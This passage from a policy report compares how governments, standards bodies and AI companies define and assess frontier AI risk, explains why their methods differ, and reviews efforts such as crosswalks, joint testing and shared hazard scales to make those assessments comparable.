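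Outsiders also can't easily check the limits companies choose. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies in their study below 25% for defining risk tolerance in terms others could verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies differ in what they promise to do once a model exceeds a limit. Some may only pause development, while others may delete the model.

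### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies usually define acceptable risk in the nuclear and aviation industries, and companies have to prove that they meet the requirements. The table gives some of the numbers reported by Behrens and Özcan and by Ziosi and colleagues.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
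| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor a year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million per reactor a year |
| French nuclear power | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor a year |
| British nuclear power | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |

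These limits are easier to understand when applied to a whole industry. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year and a certain failure happens at the highest rate the American limit allows, it will occur about once in twenty years. A country with 100 reactors at the American limit for core damage would expect one such accident a century, compared with one in a thousand years at the French limit. Experienced regulators can evidently disagree by a factor of ten, but everyone can see how large the disagreement is.

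British regulators put less weight on numbers. They require operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator submits a safety case that lists the hazards and shows that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. The operator would have to install a cheap pump that halved the risk of an accident, but wouldn't have to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on a tiny improvement. The regulator judges each plant separately, so two plants can be acceptable at different levels of risk.

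An ALARP rule for AI would remove much of the incentive to use competitors' carelessness as an excuse. If a company could cheaply check the identity of users who want advanced hacking help, it would have to do so even if its competitors didn't, because their carelessness wouldn't make the check more expensive. But ALARP alone could permit an extremely dangerous model if its developer had tried every affordable safeguard. It therefore works best with an upper limit on risk, like the one for British nuclear plants.

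### Whether numerical limits suit AI

The fullest argument for numerical risk estimates is *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a meeting of experts at Oxford. It recommends grouping AI systems by expected harm, with safeguards for each group, and estimating that harm numerically where possible. Regulators could then add up the risk from different companies, which they can't do with capability test results. The total matters because the public is exposed to all the companies' models at once.

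Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the most promising field for quantifying AI risk. Insurers, police and companies already have records of attacks, and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably happen before major ones, so analysts can correct their estimates as incidents occur. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate, and damage to fundamental rights or to public information may be impossible to quantify. For these harms, Caputo and colleagues would use detailed scenarios, and would rely on capability thresholds only where scenarios don't work either.

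Critics can reasonably object that the precision of aviation limits depends on knowledge AI developers don't have. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can confirm that a design meets the American limit by watching one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate whether it does from the failure rates of parts they have tested many times. An AI model has no comparable parts, and unlike an engine, it faces criminals looking for new ways to make it fail.

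Choosing the unit for a risk limit is also difficult. A limit per flight hour works because flights are similar and airlines count the hours. If a government allowed each AI model a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and companies released 300 such models with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3% a year. A limit on the combined risk of all models would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among competing companies.

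Even if regulators agreed on a limit and a unit, they would still have to decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the best estimate of a model's risk is 1 in 30,000, but the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 3,000. A regulator who used the best estimate would approve the model, and one who used the upper end of the range would reject it.

These objections are strong against a limit as precise as the one in aviation, but weaker against a rough upper limit, because some risks would exceed it even on optimistic assumptions. If a company estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe at between 1% and 20%, even the low end would be 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. A rough limit would be of little use for models whose risk is close to it, and an ALARP rule could be more useful for those.

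A government could also accept more risk in return for larger benefits, as regulators in other industries do. Caputo and colleagues support this in principle but think the benefits of AI are still too hard to measure for a reliable comparison. IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, lists cost-benefit analysis as one method. Ziosi and colleagues, citing the standard, warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that cannot be given a monetary value.

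## Why the terms and methods differ

Frameworks differ in which models they cover, how they define and score risk, and how much risk they accept. Where a framework comes from explains only some of the differences. The European Union tends to pass binding laws, while federal agencies in the United States mostly issue voluntary guidance, and this accounts for much of the difference in legal force. But frameworks also differ within a single country, as many do in Britain.

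Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a three-part report on AI risk. DSIT prepared the main discussion paper. According to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, Annex A came from the Government Office for Science, and Annex B drew on sources that included intelligence assessments. All three parts use the same definition of frontier AI. The annexes were prepared under the same prime minister and with access to the same published science, but Annex A describes scenarios for 2030 without giving their probabilities, while Annex B looks no further than 2025 and gives numerical meanings to phrases such as "unlikely".

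Other British guidance varies just as much. The *AI and data protection risk toolkit* from the ICO, the data protection regulator, covers risks to individuals' rights and freedoms. The UK government's *Generative AI* (2025) lists features that AI products should have before schools and colleges can consider them safe. *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, from Government Communications, covers the cultural, organisational and human problems of introducing AI at work.

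Five other explanations seem more promising than nationality:

- The documents do different jobs.
- Their writers come from different professions.
- They assess different things: an organisation, an application or a model.
- The science is unsettled, so there is no agreed measure to adopt.
- Politics and commercial interests shape them.

### Different jobs

A definition that suits one purpose can be useless for another, so the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, doesn't look for one correct definition. It collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and distinguishes three purposes for them. Researchers who want to build AI need definitions that set out their field's boundaries and goals. People who study its effects need definitions that include its uses and users. Regulators need definitions that identify who has to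 obey a rule.

Legal definitions have to meet more conditions than other definitions do. They should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and neither too broad nor too narrow. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a developer should be able to tell whether a model qualifies before releasing it, and ideally before building it. These conditions conflict. For example, a compute threshold is more precise than "the most advanced models" but less flexible.

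When lawmakers use a precise proxy for a risk, the proxy can stop matching the risk. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without strictly putting them in orbit. Foresight papers don't have this problem because their scenarios don't set rules that anyone would gain by evading.

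If the job determines the method, officials who do the same job in different countries should use similar methods. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency guides public bodies, as does the British toolkit of September 2026. Its *Threshold assessment* uses the same five words for likelihood as the toolkit, from "rare" to "almost certain", and also has five levels of consequence. Australian officials look up each pair of levels in a table, whereas British officials multiply two scores. In Britain, an unlikely but severe risk and an almost certain but minor one both score 10. In Australia, the first is "high" and the second "medium", which seems better because it gives more weight to severity.

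The two countries share a language and much administrative tradition, so a similar match with China would be better evidence. Some terms differ despite the common format. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* uses "inherent risk" to mean the risk with existing standard controls in place, whereas safety engineers usually mean the risk before any safeguards.

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) kept producing scenarios after the governing party changed in July 2024, because people were still doing the job the method was designed for. Its new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, reports that officials across government have used the earlier set widely and regularly ask for it.

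Laws don't always set precise requirements, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses as "deliberately open-ended". The Act states precisely who has duties but is vague about how they should carry them out. European lawmakers left the details to standards bodies, whose documents have to be definite. If a company follows an approved European standard, regulators presume that it complies with the law, which is called a "presumption of conformity". According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, a document containing only guidance and recommendations can't create this presumption. ISO 31000 contains only guidelines, so a company can't rely on it to show compliance.

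### Different professions

People trained in risk management, product safety, intelligence analysis or biosafety tend to bring their field's terms and methods with them when they start working on AI. If this helps explain the differences, a document on AI risk should resemble older documents from the same profession, even those that have nothing to do with AI.

Many approaches to assessing AI risk draw on other fields. The UK government's toolkit follows the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on managing risk in public bodies. Annex B uses the probability yardstick of British intelligence analysts. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on those for biological laboratories. Tatjana Evas of the European Commission presented the AI Act as "enhanced product regulation" in *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024).

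The split between definitions of risk predates frontier AI, so disputes about frontier AI can't have caused it. Standards bodies were already treating safety and general risk management separately in 2002. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk in terms of harm, dates from 2014, and the current ISO 31000, whose definition also includes gains, dates from 2018.

Professions can also use the same word for different things. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of "threat modelling" in their 2026 survey of open problems. In cybersecurity, the term means working out how someone could attack a system, but in frontier AI it often means working out how the AI system could harm others. A bank that asked its security team for a "threat model" of a chatbot might get a report on how to protect the chatbot from hackers that doesn't cover how hackers could use it to harm other people.

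Their other example is "likelihood", which risk managers use as a synonym for probability but statisticians don't. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. A fair coin would do that about 12% of the time, so a statistician would say that the likelihood that the coin is fair, given this result, is about 12%. The probability that it is fair is presumably far higher, because nearly all coins are fair. Many AI researchers are trained in statistics, so they and risk managers could easily misread each other's reports.

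Profession probably influences a government's methods separately from the job the government wants done. The two explanations overlap a lot, because a government chooses intelligence analysts when it wants to know about attackers and product-safety lawyers when it wants to regulate products. They can be told apart when a profession's tools fit the job poorly, as in the AI Act. Its writers wanted to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, and they used the CE mark and harmonised standards, the usual European tools for products such as toys and machinery. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that nobody had used these tools before to certify that something respects fundamental rights. An engineer can measure the force needed to pull the eye off a teddy bear, but there is no similar test for whether a hiring tool respects an applicant's dignity.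 Lawmakers who considered only the job would probably have chosen different tools.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft European standard on AI risk management that covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

### An organisation, an application or a model

Two assessors may both say they are assessing "the AI" but be looking at different things. For the hospital chatbot that drafts discharge letters, the hospital's managers ask what it could do to their budget, staff and reputation. The company that built it for hospitals asks how often it writes a wrong dose. The company that trained the underlying model asks whether somebody could use that model to make a nerve agent. Their assessments could have almost no findings in common even if all three were done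 perfectly.

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes ISO 31000, which defines risk management as activities "to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". The Joint Research Centre sees this focus on the organisation as fundamentally different from that of the AI Act, whose standards must deal with the dangers that products pose to individuals. It recommends drawing instead on the standards for other European product-safety laws and adding what is new about AI.

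The EU itself uses several methods, as would be expected if the method depends on what is being assessed. Its standards for high-risk applications address the risks of a product with an intended use. The Commission left out the duties of general-purpose model providers when it requested those standards, and the Code of Practice covers those duties with capability tiers. NIST similarly has a general framework for organisations and a separate draft guide on the misuse of models.

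This also helps explain why model developers avoid estimating probabilities. The hospital can multiply its error rate by the number of letters it sends to work out how many wrong doses to expect. A general-purpose model has no fixed setting and no comparable number to multiply by. Its developer can test what the model can do, but has to guess what millions of people will do with it.

But the boundaries between organisation, application and model are not very firm. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies such as Microsoft and Google both develop AI and provide it to customers, and that other firms fine-tune models for new uses, which makes it harder to separate users from producers. Someone also has to choose what to assess, and the explanation doesn't fully account for that choice. The EU, for example, could have regulated only the hospital's use of the chatbot and not the model. The explanation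 also can't account for differences between assessments of the same thing. California and the EU both have rules for general-purpose models, but their compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

### Unsettled science

Authorities have no agreed measure of AI risk to adopt. The UK government's Annex A noted in 2023 that there were no universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous characteristics. It found quantitative forecasts of limited use because they rest on assumptions about the future and can leave out factors such as regulation or public attitudes. Experts interviewed for the annex expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never.

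The UK government's Annex B also notes the lack of consensus on how to measure and compare models. It therefore covers only the main risks and the period up to 2025. GO-Science looked further ahead but gave no probabilities for that longer period. Unsettled science explains why neither team produced a full calculation of risk, but their different compromises had more to do with their jobs. GO-Science did use phrases such as "almost certain" about progress over the next few years, so its staff had no professional objection to probability words for short periods.

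The 2026 survey by Ziosi and colleagues provides the best evidence on how much the science matters. It lists the open problems at each step of risk management and classifies them by type. Some problems reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Others arise because frontier AI, or the way companies handle it, does not fit established risk management. In the rest, people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. The table counts the 36 problems that the survey classifies, from planning through to safeguards built into AI systems.

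| Step | Lack of consensus | Misfit with established risk management | Poor implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Identification | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 10 |

Only eight of the 36 problems come from a lack of consensus, and five of those are in analysis, where assessors estimate the risk. One of the five is how to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve, since small changes in a prompt can alter the results. None of the eight are in planning or evaluation, where people decide what to protect and how much risk to accept. More research would therefore help assessors measure risk, but it wouldn't determine where a regulator should set a limit.

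Half the problems arise because established risk management methods don't fit frontier AI. For example, risk managers often add up separate risks to judge the total, but nobody knows how to add the risk of a cyberattack to the risk of discrimination. In a typical implementation problem, companies apply their criteria for acceptable risk inconsistently, so outsiders can't compare the results.

These counts are only a rough guide. They don't measure how serious each problem is, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list can mean researchers don't yet understand an area well enough to describe its problems. Some labels are also debatable. The survey classifies the lack of a shared baseline for marginal risk as poor implementation, which implies that people agree on the right approach. But companies use and defend several baselines, so the problem could just as well be classified as a lack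 of consensus.

Science also cannot settle some of the differences. Training compute has a clear definition, but California and the EU chose different thresholds for it. No discovery about AI will determine whether "unlikely" should mean 5–20% or 25–35%. Even in nuclear engineering, a mature field, French and American limits on reactor accidents differ by about a factor of ten.

### Politics and interests

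If politics shapes the frameworks, they should change with governments, even without new evidence about AI, as American documents have. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI, told NIST to remove several topics from its framework, and later renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. In Britain, the AI Security Institute writes that it has adapted its research programme to "government and international priorities" as well as to changes in AI.

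Diplomacy influenced what governments discussed at Bletchley. Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington think tank, observed in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the talks on cybersecurity seemed limited to threats from criminals and other non-state groups. American officials at the time worried a great deal about attacks by the Chinese state. But the British had invited China, and an argument about Chinese hackers would have defeated much of the purpose of the invitation.

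Critics also thought the summit's focus on frontier models served large companies. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave the example of an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that wasn't existential for him. Frank reports that many campaigners saw the narrow scope as evidence that corporate interests had captured AI safety. Most of the civil society groups in London for the summit weren't invited and met at the British Library instead.

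An organisation's interests can affect who it proposes should judge the risk. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals from different kinds of organisation. OpenAI proposed that its own teams do most of the work. A proposal from three campaign groups, including the AI Now Institute, relied on federal agencies, Congress and independent auditors with full access to companies' data. It also called for action against "toxic competition" in the AI industry, a danger OpenAI's proposal didn't list among the things to govern. There was no consensus among the five proposals on which techniques reduce risk most effectively.

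These differences may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI was answering a British request for companies to set out their own voluntary commitments, which explains why it wrote about its own teams at least as well as self-interest does.

Commercial interests can also affect the evidence. The UK government's Annex A warns that many experts who predict the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence have a financial stake in it, and that competition for investment very probably influences what companies say. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and might have been able to block publication of bad results. Of the ten problems they classify as poor implementation, four explicitly mention incentives. Their classification has no separate category for politics, so the poor implementation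 category probably includes some political effects.

Secrecy can also keep methods different. Foreign officials can't align their tests with the American framework for testing models' hacking abilities because it is unpublished.

Political explanations are too easy to find, because almost any choice benefits somebody. A company that uses capability thresholds benefits by not having to state how many deaths it would risk, but it may also sincerely believe that nobody can estimate the number. Some choices don't fit a simple account of industry influence. California's lawmakers, for example, halved the number of casualties in their definition of a catastrophe, which brings more incidents within the law. Politics seems to have affected names, lists of harms and access to information more than methods. The White House's instructions to NIST, for instance, did not cover how to score a risk.

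### Which explanation fits which difference

Most differences have more than one cause. The table gives the explanation that best fits each difference and the main reason for preferring it.

| Difference | Best explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in laws, comparisons with other models in summit papers | Different jobs | Developers must know in advance whether a law applies to them |
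| Probability words in Annex B, scenarios in Annex A | Different jobs | GO-Science used probability words too, but only for the near future |
| Whether "risk" includes gains | Different professions | The split in the standards is older than frontier AI |
| What "unlikely" and "threat" mean | Different professions | Each meaning comes from an older field |
| "Catastrophic" from £1 million in one British document and from tens of billions in another | Different things assessed | One scale is for a department's project, the other for the whole country |
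| Capability thresholds instead of estimates of risk | Unsettled science, and different things assessed | A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and there is little data on attacks |
| Whether lists include bias and misinformation | Politics, and different jobs | The White House ordered changes without citing new evidence of harm |
| Who sets the limit on acceptable risk | Politics and interests | In aviation and nuclear power, regulators usually set it |

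The last row is the least certain. Governments may leave the limit to AI companies because the companies lobbied for it, or because officials don't know enough yet to set one. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents and tests to learn from. But a regulator could set a rough upper limit without good data, and most haven't, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole reason.

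None of the five explanations accounts for the exact numbers. A law needs some threshold for compute, but that is no reason to choose 10^26 over 10^25, and there is no evidence for defining a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties rather than some other number. Some of the numbers were copied from earlier documents. For example, California took its compute threshold from President Biden's order, and New York took its definition of catastrophic risk from California.

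## Attempts to make assessments comparable

Governments, companies and researchers have tried to align the documents that describe AI risk, the tests that measure it and the legal duties that follow. They have made the most progress with documents. Risk estimates and risk limits are much harder to align because someone has to produce them first.

### Crosswalks and shared templates

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework to those of another. NIST has published several for its AI Risk Management Framework, including crosswalks to ISO/IEC 23894 and to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI. It has also worked with the governments of Singapore and Japan on crosswalks to their national guidance.

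Suppose a hospital has used NIST's framework to assess its chatbot, and a partner hospital abroad asks whether it follows ISO/IEC 23894. Staff can use the crosswalk to see that ISO's identification step corresponds to parts of NIST's "map" function. They have already listed dangers such as wrong doses there, and can reuse that list.

The two hospitals' results still may not be comparable, because neither framework prescribes a scale. In its 2024 guidance on mapping standards, NIST describes a basic crosswalk as showing only that two items are related. A stricter kind of mapping also shows whether one requirement equals another, contains it or overlaps with it. It takes longer to prepare but shows readers which gaps remain.

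Translation can introduce differences that aren't in the original. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of the Chinese guidance, includes an English text that translates the same Chinese term as "secondary" risks in one heading and "derivative" risks in another. Someone using the English headings to map this framework to others could easily treat these as two categories.

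Companies have started to align their documents too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses headings from the EU's Code of Practice, including "systemic risk acceptance determination", and has tiers for the Code's four specified risks. California also encourages alignment by requiring large developers to document how their safety frameworks align with national and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

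A company can start from METR's template, which combines elements of the Code, California's act and existing company policies. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the rules, and does not believe that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

### Standards and best practice

European standards for the AI Act have more force than a crosswalk, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the European Commission's request. With a shared standard, inspectors in Spain and Poland could check the same kinds of records for two different hiring tools. But these standards cover only high-risk applications, so they won't make assessments of frontier models comparable.

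A committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is writing a consensus standard for frontier AI models. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announces that the standard will cover the "unique risks" of frontier AI, from identification to treatment. Companies may be more willing to follow a standard they helped write, but they could also use their seats on the committee to keep strict limits out of it.

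Britain plans to try out methods before anyone turns them into standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that AI has outpaced several risk management practices, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute wants to work with developers on new technical practices and controls that could later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to make them mandatory.

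The institute couldn't impose them anyway, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks, which technical best practice can't settle, and the second is the lack of legal access to models.

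In the United States, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact from September. Internal controls are a company's own checks, such as a rule on who must approve a release. Auditors could check all six participating companies against the same standards. It isn't yet known whether the standards will include a limit on risk.

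The White House and several leading companies have also released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

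### Joint testing

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the government institutes, has tried to align their tests. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so a shared method would not automatically cover Chinese tests.

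In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The network completed its first guidance document on best practice when its members met in Seoul in July 2026.

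An invented example shows how large the effect of method can be. Two institutes give a model the same 100 hacking exercises, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each one on any attempt. The first institute allows one attempt and can expect 20 successes. The second allows five and counts an exercise as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, it can expect

100 × (1 − 0.8^5) ≈ 67

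successes. A government that saw only the two scores might conclude that the second institute had tested a much more dangerous model. A shared protocol would prevent this by fixing the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed. Some differences would remain, since with one attempt at each exercise, scores of 17 and 24 could easily come from the same model by chance.

Joint tests are probably the most useful of these efforts for the analysis step, because one institute can rely on another's measurement without repeating it. The institute would still have to estimate the risk.

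### Categories and scores for safeguards

Companies describe their safeguards in such different ways that it can be hard to tell whether two of them do the same thing. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from August 2026, sorts current practices into five types at three levels:

| Level | Practices |
|---|---|
| Model | Filtering the data before training, and further training afterwards |
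| Deployment | Monitoring use, and controlling who has access |
| Governance | Testing before release, to inform decisions about it |

An assessor could use these types to find out what a company means by "robust mitigations". But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, divides safeguards differently, with a separate category for protecting a model from theft. GovAI's five types, which concern misuse, include no such category, so an assessor who relied on them alone could miss the danger that someone steals the model and removes its safeguards.

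Assessors can also know that a safeguard exists without knowing how well it works. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common rating for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. As Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the rating would reflect how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

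CVSS is an encouraging precedent because people in many countries use it, but its user guide says that it measures severity, not risk. A flaw that scores 9.8 in a program nobody uses may pose less risk than one that scores 6 in software that every bank uses. Similarly, two equally severe jailbreaks could pose different risks if one company fixed its jailbreak within an hour and another left its jailbreak open for a month.

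Another approach is to make companies disclose their choices without standardising them. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations of models since August 2026. But *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office is enforcing the law using definitions that are hard to compare and that it has little power over. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would show the choices behind companies' safety claims, including what "safe" means, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. If two companies reported finding no dangerous hacking ability, the AI Office might learn that one had stopped looking after two days and the other after six weeks.

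### A common hazard scale

An American proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have the government itself rate the models. The document names no author or issuer. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and would have federal agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

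The nuclear categories that inspired the proposal depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how far the harm could spread. AI has no measurable equivalent to the amount of radioactive material. Training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, so the agencies would have to rely on capability tests, despite their uncertainties.

The proposal also borrows from biosafety, and seems to combine risk groups, which rate microbes, with biosafety levels, which rate a laboratory's precautions. The two often match, but not always, because growing large quantities of a microbe can be more dangerous than examining a small sample. A model's danger also depends on its use, so a single level for the model would be too strict in some settings or too lax in others.

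Even so, a public scale would be better than having each developer invent its own tiers, because a hospital, an insurer or a foreign regulator could look up what "level 3" meant. But as with Anthropic's numbered thresholds, it isn't clear that the same number would mean equal danger in different fields.

### Recognising another government's rules

Governments can also keep their own rules but accept compliance with someone else's. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois could do this. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal requirements instead. As long as it follows them, the state treats it as complying with the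 matching state rules.

California and New York let developers follow a federal standard instead of state requirements only when reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois also allows this for safety frameworks and independent audits. In all three states, a developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also breaks state law. A state could therefore give legal force to voluntary federal guidance, though only for developers that chose to follow it.

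Incident reporting is a sensible place to start aligning the rules. A developer might have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York, 15 days to report the same incident in California, and a different deadline under the EU's Code. The clauses in the American laws cover only federal rules, so they don't help with the European report.

Whether two rules are "substantially equivalent" may also be hard to judge. Suppose a federal rule gave developers five days to report an incident but applied only to incidents with more than 100 casualties. It would be stricter than California's act on timing but narrower in coverage. An official would have to decide which difference mattered more, and two states could reasonably disagree.

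State officials also have to be able to read the federal standard. The White House's framework for testing hacking abilities is secret, and the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds that the director of the National Security Agency both sets its standard and decides which models meet it. Because nobody outside can catch a mistake, a state that accepted such a framework as equivalent to its own would mostly be trusting the director.

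Recognition could also deprive a state of information. In their Carnegie report on California's act, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. They expect many governments to want confidence in safety tests before allowing a model's release, and reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. If California let developers file incident reports with the federal government instead, and never saw those reports, developers would save time but the state would lose some of the evidence it passed the act to collect. A good agreement would therefore include sharing the reports.

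### Translating a "High" cyber rating

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has reached "High" for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches that level if it removes obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A British department wants to enter the finding in the UK government's toolkit, and the EU's AI Office wants to know what it means for systemic risk.

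The toolkit scores events, so the department has to choose one. It picks a break-in that takes its benefits website offline. If attackers make n serious attempts a year and each has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The developer's announcement contains neither number. The table uses invented ones, for a period of one year.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success for each | Yearly chance of a break-in | Likelihood score |
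|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 10 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1 |
| Attackers use the model, but the department patches faster | 20 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 1 |
| Attackers use the model and defences stay the same | 20 | 0.8% | 15% | 2 |
| Many more attackers use the model | 60 | 0.8% | 38% | 3 |

The department also needs an impact score. If the website would be offline for 30 hours, the downtime scores 5, and a cost of £150,000 scores 3. The impact score is then 5, or 4 if the department averages the two. The final risk score after the model's release could therefore range from 1 × 4 = 4 to 3 × 5 = 15, with all of these scores consistent with "High".

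The first step in translating the rating into EU terms is easier, because the Code already treats cyberattacks as a systemic risk and the developer could use "High" as one of its own tiers. But the AI Office can't tell from the rating alone whether the risk is acceptable. It also needs the developer's risk estimate and chosen limit.

The department's score can't fill that gap, because it covers only one website. If 1,000 similar public bodies were in the third situation, they could expect about 150 break-ins a year instead of 39, but that would take 20,000 serious attempts. Criminals may not have enough skilled people to make that many, but a model that automates whole attacks could remove that limit. So the estimate for the EU depends on how many attacks criminals would run at once. That number matters little to the department as long as it can estimate the attempts on its own website.

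| Step | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "High" to an event in the toolkit | The type of danger | The target, its defences and the period |
| Event to likelihood score | Nothing | The number of attempts, and their success rate against current safeguards and defences |
| Event to impact score | Nothing | The downtime and the cost |
| "High" to an EU systemic risk | The category, and perhaps the tier | Whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to the model |
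| EU systemic risk to a decision on acceptability | The test results | Probability and severity across the EU, the strength of safeguards, the safety margin and the limit |

A score cannot be translated back into the situation that produced it. A score of 10 could come from the hackers in the third situation or from a faulty update unrelated to the model.

### Whether to standardise now

Common terms would save work for developers and regulators. A developer that sells one model in California, New York and the EU now has to describe similar tests under different headings and report similar incidents on different schedules. Its engineers could spend some of that time on safeguards instead. A small institute can't repeat every test that a larger one has run, and common terms would make it easier to use the larger one's results.

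CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus, among American states and abroad, on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. OpenAI has called for governments to harmonise their rules on transparency and accountability. It operates in many countries and has an interest in dealing with one set of rules, which is a reason to check which rules it proposes. But differing rules do make developers duplicate work.

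Public comparison could also put pressure on careless developers. If every company reported how often attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded under the same test conditions, customers and journalists could see whose safeguards failed most often.

The main argument against moving quickly is that nobody yet knows which measures are good. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Companies would base their tests, staffing and contracts on an official measure, and many would then resist replacing it. They would also have a reason to improve their scores without making their models safer.

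Using different test methods also helps to catch mistakes. Suppose each of three methods has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If three institutes all use the same method, the chance stays at 20%, and when the method does miss the ability, their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable. Real test methods share many weaknesses, so the benefit of variety is smaller than in this example, but it is unlikely to be zero.

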